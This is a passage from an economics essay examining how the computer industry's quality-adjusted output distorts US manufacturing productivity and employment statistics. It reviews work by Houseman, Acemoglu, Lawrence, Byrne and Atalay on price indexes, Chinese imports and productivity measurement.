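| 51 observations, simple regression | 0.23 (0.07) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| 51 observations, with instrument | 0.06 (0.11) | 1.07 (0.74) |
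| 48 observations, simple regression | 0.23 (0.05) | 0.50 (0.07) |
| 48 observations, with instrument | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.34) |

Houseman and colleagues blame the computer industry for distorting the instrumented results for all manufacturing, which imply that higher demand creates almost no factory jobs. They call this implausible, but a state official who took it at face value might conclude that there is no point in promoting manufacturing. With computers included, the instrument largely measures product improvement instead of demand. In New Mexico, for example, the computer industry accounted for 81 percent of manufacturing value added in 1997, so the industry's national growth of 22 percent a year predicts enormous growth in the state. But most of that national growth came from a falling price index and gave plants no reason to hire.

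The estimates differ greatly in precision. A range of two standard errors on either side of an estimate roughly shows which values are consistent with the data. With 51 observations, the range for all manufacturing is about −0.15 to 0.27, which excludes the expected value of 1. Without computers it is −0.4 to 2.5, which includes both no effect and an effect more than twice as large as expected. Dropping three small places halves the standard error of the estimate without computers and narrows its range to between just above zero and about 1.4, so the result becomes barely statistically significant.

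The test therefore gives good evidence that the official totals don't show the expected link between demand and jobs, but much weaker evidence that the link is close to one-for-one in the rest of manufacturing. The simple regressions are more precise, and their β more than doubles when computers are left out, but they have the problem the instrument was meant to solve. Also correcting for offshoring bias hardly changes the instrumented estimates, which become 0.99 and 0.70.

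Houseman and colleagues say the regression doesn't explain why factory employment fell so sharply after 2000. The constant, α, measures the job loss that changes in output don't account for. In the smaller sample without computers, a state whose output stayed the same would still have lost about a quarter of its factory jobs between 1997 and 2007. Automation, offshoring and other causes of higher output per worker could all have contributed, and the regression can't separate their effects.

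### The same distortion in research on imports

Other economists ran into the same problem while studying Chinese competition. In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag*, Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016) compared American manufacturing industries that faced large increases in imports from China with those that faced smaller increases. American demand can also drive imports, so they used the growth of imports from China in eight other high-income countries as an instrument.

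For each extra percentage point a year of exposure to imports from China, American factories' shipments fell by about 1.1 percent a year in dollar terms. The estimated fall in real shipments was only 0.2 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chinese competition appeared to have pushed down prices without reducing the quantity of goods that American factories made.

Acemoglu and colleagues traced this result to the 28 detailed industries in computer and electronics manufacturing. Imports from China grew quickly in those industries while prices fell sharply and real output soared, so including them hid the fall in quantities elsewhere. Without them, dollar shipments fell by about 1 percent and real shipments by about 0.9 percent. This evidence is stronger than the state regression because it draws on several hundred industries and both real-shipment estimates are similarly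 precise.

Houseman describes a similar result from 2014, when Acemoglu and others studied whether manufacturers that invested heavily in information technology raised their productivity faster. They did, but the relationship largely disappeared when the economists left out the industry that makes computers. Where heavy users of the technology did raise labor productivity quickly, their output fell and their employment fell even faster. Automation should lower costs and help a company sell more, so Houseman thinks this pattern fits import competition better than automation.

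Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that if Chinese import competition had not increased after 1999, American manufacturers would have employed 560,000 more people in 2011. Including factories that lost orders because their customers were losing sales to China raises the figure to 985,000. That is less than a fifth of the more than five million factory jobs lost after 2000. Houseman and colleagues wrote in a note that Chinese imports caused a substantial share, "potentially most", of the decline before the 2008 recession. Acemoglu's estimates support "substantial" but not "most", although they leave out some wider effects, such as the spending that communities lose when a plant closes.

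## How the paper was received, and whether quality adjustment goes too far

Few people disputed the arithmetic. Robert Atkinson and colleagues at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation had published similar calculations in 2012, as Houseman and colleagues acknowledge. Atkinson's group went further, treating the official output figures as wrong. They estimated that manufacturing output fell 11 percent between 2000 and 2010, when the government reported a 16 percent rise. In 2014, Martin Baily and Barry Bosworth of the Brookings Institution also found that manufacturing had no productivity lead outside computers, but they rejected talk of a sudden crisis because manufacturing's share of employment had been falling for half a century.

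Journalists were slower to notice. In 2016 Binyamin Appelbaum of the New York Times wrote that American manufacturing could have no revival because "there has been no collapse". He argued that automation had cut jobs, but that the inflation-adjusted value of factory output had just reached a record. Houseman replied in the Upjohn Institute's *Is American Manufacturing in Decline?* that analysts like Appelbaum had misread the numbers.

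IndustryWeek's *No, American Manufacturing Isn't Really Booming* reported that the computer industry's value added had risen 45 percent in current dollars since 1997, and 699 percent after price adjustment. The columnist supported quality adjustment in inflation statistics but thought it could confuse people who wanted to know how manufacturing was doing, a view close to Houseman's.

Others made stronger claims than Houseman did. Kenneth Thomas had already called the productivity gains a mirage, and Quartz ran a 2018 headline calling the misreading of the statistics an "epic mistake" that had led to the loss of millions of American jobs. Houseman and her co-authors say only that misleading statistics shaped the policy debate. Blaming the statistics for lost jobs would also require showing that better-informed governments would have adopted different policies and that those policies would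 have worked.

In December 2025 the economist Brad DeLong introduced the computer industry's role with the words "We have long known" in *How Has U.S. Manufacturing Been Going Over the Past Generation?* (DeLong 2025). By then he was more interested in whether the measurements were credible.

### Lawrence's longer view

Robert Lawrence continued to defend the productivity explanation for the loss of factory jobs. In *Recent US Manufacturing Employment* (2017) he repeated the argument of his brief with Edwards, that productivity had grown fast while demand was weak, and pointed to the same pattern in other industrial countries. After 2010 productivity growth slowed and factory employment held up. He took this as the same relationship in reverse.

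The international comparison is good evidence about the long decline, since American trade deficits can't explain why other rich countries also moved away from factory work. It is much weaker evidence about why the United States lost a fifth of its factory jobs between 2000 and 2007. Without computers, the lead in productivity growth that Lawrence relies on is also much smaller, and in Houseman's calculation, productivity's share of the jobs gap since 1977 falls from 85 to 39 percent.

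Lawrence's supporters could answer that computers belong in the calculation because people who get more computing power for their money may spend less on it. That is a fair point about spending, but including computers makes more than half of the effect depend on how one industry's prices are measured.

### Are the computer figures right?

Houseman and colleagues had doubts about those prices. The indexes value a computer by its hardware, but its owner also benefits from software and from exchanging files with other people. When some users upgrade, others may have to upgrade too just to keep working with them. Statisticians then record better machines at lower prices, even though the people forced to upgrade can do no more than before.

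The chapter cites two studies of related problems. In 2000, Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg examined excessive upgrades in the software industry. In 2004, Robert Feenstra and Christopher Knittel considered buyers who choose a more powerful computer than they need because they expect future software to require it. In the short run, the fall in measured prices overstates what those buyers gain.

The chapter also says that the producer price index for microprocessors fell by 52 percent a year from 1997 to 2011, which looks doubtful because rates that Lawrence gave in a 2017 footnote imply a fall of roughly 34 percent. If dollar sales were flat over those 14 years, a 52 percent annual fall would multiply real output by about 29,000, and a 34 percent fall by about 340. The chapter's growth rates don't depend on which figure is right, because Houseman and her co-authors calculated them from BEA's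 industry accounts and used the microprocessor index only to explain them. But nobody should rely on the 52 percent figure until someone has reconciled it with Lawrence's.

David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (2018) that the official price indexes for chips fell too slowly, at least after the early 2000s. BLS tracked the prices of individual chip models. During the 2000s Intel largely stopped cutting the list prices of older chips as it introduced faster ones, so the index barely moved even though buyers were getting much more for their money. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2026), Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues summarize the 2018 paper as finding that price declines were understated by more than 15 percentage points between 2000 and 2013.

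This is compatible with the worry about forced upgrades, since chips may have improved faster than the index showed while their owners benefited less than the extra speed suggests. The chip research matters more for measuring factory output, because a processor is just as fast if its owner only uses it for email. If Byrne and his co-authors are right, the computer industry's real output probably grew even faster than the official 22 percent a year, and excluding the industry would lower manufacturing growth by more than the official figures show.

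### Comparing consumer and producer prices

Enghin Atalay and Nicole Kimmel of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, with Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago, looked for the same problem across the economy. They first circulated their paper in 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

Atalay and colleagues' method relies on BLS measuring many prices twice. The Consumer Price Index covers what households pay, and BEA uses it to calculate the real value of consumer purchases. The Producer Price Index covers what domestic businesses charge, and BEA uses it to calculate the real value of most factory output. BLS applies hedonic methods to 36 of the 273 basic items in the consumer index but to only three narrow categories in the producer index: computers, microprocessors and broadband access. Atalay and colleagues suspect that the consumer index gets more attention because tax brackets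 and Social Security benefits depend on it. When consumer prices fall faster than producer prices, they therefore treat the gap as a sign that the producer index has missed some improvement in quality.

Televisions show the largest gap. From 1997 to 2023 their consumer prices fell by an average of 15.4 percent a year, while the deflator for American makers of audio and video equipment fell by 1.1 percent. The import price index for that equipment, which begins in 2006, fell by 2.9 percent a year. Households buy both domestic and imported goods, so Atalay and colleagues combine the two producer-side measures:

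producer inflation = Σⱼ sⱼ × [(1 − mⱼ) × domestic price growthⱼ + mⱼ × import price growthⱼ]

Here s is product j's share of a category of consumer spending, and m is the share of that product that is imported. Producer inflation for televisions is −1.7 percent a year. DeLong's comment gives the fall as 3.0 percent, a figure the revised paper has replaced. Over 26 years, television prices fell to about 2 percent of their 1997 level by the consumer index and to just under two-thirds of it by the producer measure.

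The gap is much smaller for computers, because BEA makes its own quality adjustment. In a companion paper, *Quality Adjustment in Industry Deflators Strengthens Estimated Innovation–Productivity Relationships*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) report that consumer prices for computers fell by 12.9 percent a year and BEA's deflator for computer makers fell by 10.9 percent. The BLS producer index fell by only 5.0 percent a year.

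Across all durable goods, producer-side prices rose 2.6 points a year faster than consumer prices. That doesn't mean productivity growth was 2.6 points too low, because factories also buy goods whose prices BLS mismeasures. Total factor productivity growth equals the growth of input prices, weighted by their shares of cost, minus the growth of output prices. If wages are measured correctly, then:

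understatement of productivity growth = overstatement of output price growth − cost-weighted overstatement of input price growth

Suppose statisticians overstate price growth by 5 percentage points a year for a television maker's products and by 3 points for the parts and equipment that make up 60 percent of its costs. Its measured productivity growth is then too low by 5 − 0.6 × 3, or 3.2 points. Atalay and colleagues make this calculation for every industry using BEA's input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, and a similar table for investment goods. Measured productivity growth is slightly too high for most businesses outside manufacturing, because they buy computers whose improvement statisticians miss and so appear to use fewer inputs than they do.

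On the revised estimates, official figures for 1997 to 2023 understate annual productivity growth by 0.65 points in manufacturing, 1.38 in durable goods and 0.35 in nondurable goods. In the 2025 version, Atalay and colleagues had put the last two at 1.7 and 0.4. The companion paper gives growth rates before and after the correction:

| Total factor productivity growth (% a year) | Measured, 1997–2009 | Corrected, 1997–2009 | Measured, 2009–2023 | Corrected, 2009–2023 |
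|---|---|---|---|---|
| All manufacturing | 1.3 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Durable goods | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Nondurable goods | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Computer industry | 7.4 | 12.7 | 1.2 | 6.9 |
| Outside manufacturing | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

### How far to trust the correction

Atalay and colleagues infer missed quality improvements from the gap between producer and consumer price indexes, without measuring the products themselves. They concede that the producer indexes could be right and the consumer indexes could overstate improvement. They think this is unlikely, because most economists expect price indexes to miss quality gains, and Byrne's detailed studies of chips, storage and communications equipment found such errors.

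Falling retail markups could also make consumer prices drop faster than factory prices, but electronics stores' margins rose slightly over the period. A harder problem is that American factories may not make the goods that households buy, so a consumer price index for televisions may be a poor guide to the price of radar. Byrne has pointed out that the electronics still assembled in the United States are largely specialized products, often for the military or other large customers.

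To test this, Atalay and Kimmel scored 360 products by hand for how specialized they were, trained a statistical model to score the rest, and dropped the industries with the most specialized products. The estimate for durable goods stayed at 1.38 points with a loose cutoff and rose to 1.60 with a strict one. This is reassuring about the remaining industries, but it can't measure how much quality the statistics miss in the dropped industries.

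The estimate also depends on how badly BLS measures import prices. The baseline assumes that the error in import prices is one and a half times the error in domestic prices. Raising that ratio to two and a half lowers the estimate for manufacturing from 0.65 to 0.44 points. Filling in the missing industries with averages from similar ones, and weighting by output, raises the estimate to 0.85.

The estimate for the computer industry is less certain. Atalay and colleagues weight its branches by consumer spending, which gives little weight to navigation, measuring and medical instruments. That branch produced almost half of the industry's output from 2010 to 2023, and its productivity growth appears slightly overstated. Weighting the branches by output instead reduces the estimated understatement of the industry's productivity growth for 2009 to 2023 from 5.7 percentage points a year to roughly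 1.6. Corrected productivity growth would then be close to 3 percent a year instead of 6.9. The estimate for all manufacturing hardly changes under output weights, because durable goods count for more.

### What this means for Houseman's argument

The new work supports the claim that one industry dominates the official totals. Atalay and colleagues find that computers accounted for nearly all of manufacturing's measured productivity growth between 1987 and 2009. Houseman had estimated the industry's share at almost half for 1997 to 2007, which includes the few years when other factories did modestly well.

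Their employment data also fit her view that the industry's growth came largely from design. In 2023, production workers made up 28 percent of the industry's American employees, compared with 49 percent in manufacturing as a whole. More than half of the industry's American employees were managers, engineers, or computing and finance staff.

But the correction weakens the case that manufacturing outside the computer industry stagnated. According to NBER's *Product Quality Improvement and US Manufacturing Productivity*, a summary of the 2025 version, the reported productivity index without computers stayed between about 100 and 107, while the corrected one reached about 118, which is still slow growth for a quarter of a century. Offshoring bias offsets part of the correction, since it inflates manufacturing productivity growth by an estimated 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year.

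The correction says nothing new about why factories cut jobs. It raises measured output per worker, but no factory installed another machine.

The correction also does not explain why productivity growth slowed. The estimated error was slightly larger before 2009 than after, so correcting it raises measured growth in both periods and does not eliminate the slowdown. Lawrence had also rejected mismeasurement as an explanation in 2017.

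Gordon and Ryu (2026), in *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, tested how much of the stagnation remains after prices are corrected. They accepted Atalay's corrections for 18 of the 19 manufacturing industries and used Byrne's estimates for computers. Official output per hour in manufacturing fell by 0.3 percent a year from 2010 to 2023, but with the new prices it grew by 0.7 percent a year. But without computers, corrected output grew by 3.0 percent a year from 1987 to 2000 and by only 0.1 percent a year over the next decade.

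This helps with a weak point in Houseman's case. In her 2018 figures, output without computers grew at the same rate from 2000 to 2007 as from 1979 to 2000, so a slowdown in output couldn't explain why employment collapsed in those seven years. Gordon and Ryu find a sharp break in 2000. They use gross output per hour rather than value added, because offshoring biases value added. The choice of measure affects the result, because gross output falls when a domestic parts maker closes, even if the company that now imports the parts adds as much value as before.

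Gordon and Ryu blame imports for the break, and note that closing the least productive plants raises an industry's average productivity. But imports can't fully explain the slowdown. Gordon and Ryu also report that productivity growth slowed more in petroleum, where imports had 5 percent of the market in 2018, than in apparel, where they had 97 percent.

Economists also disagree about how much of the productivity slowdown came from the computer industry. Atalay and colleagues attribute nearly all of the decline in total factor productivity growth to that industry. Gordon and Ryu, using output per hour, attribute 24 to 29 percent of the slowdown to it and find a slowdown in every manufacturing industry. Lashkari and Pearce (2026), in *The Productivity Paradox in US Manufacturing*, also find a slowdown throughout the sector, among both leading firms and those behind them.

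The computer industry can still dominate research results, too. In their companion paper, Atalay and colleagues compare industries' spending on research and development with their productivity growth about five years later. A one-standard-deviation increase in research intensity is associated with 0.4 percentage points more growth a year in the official data and 0.8 points more in the corrected data. Without the computer industry, the corrected estimates are about a quarter as large, though they usually remain statistically significant.

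### What the agencies were asked to do

Houseman and colleagues mainly asked the agencies for separate figures that exclude computers. The Federal Reserve already published a production index without computers, but in 2026 both Atalay and colleagues and Gordon and Ryu were still constructing their own productivity series without them. Houseman and her co-authors also asked the agencies to explain to users how the deflators affect the totals, and to publish regular comparisons between American industries and their foreign competitors, because real output growth is a poor guide to competitiveness.

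Houseman and her co-authors backed William Alterman's proposal to deal with offshoring bias through a new price index based on a survey of buyers. A company that switched from an American supplier to a cheaper Chinese one would report the lower price, and the index would record the saving. They asked for research to pilot the index and test its feasibility. Gordon and Ryu's decision to avoid value added suggests that the problem was still serious in 2026.

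The agencies have made clearer progress on quality adjustment. BLS introduced hedonic methods for microprocessors in the late 2010s, partly in response to Byrne, Oliner and Sichel. BLS doesn't revise earlier years when it changes methods, so the producer price index for the boom years still reflects the old approach. In 2018 it extended hedonic methods to smartphones in the consumer price index. But it doesn't use them in the producer price indexes for communications equipment or for audio and video equipment, the two branches of the computer industry where Atalay and colleagues estimate the largest errors.
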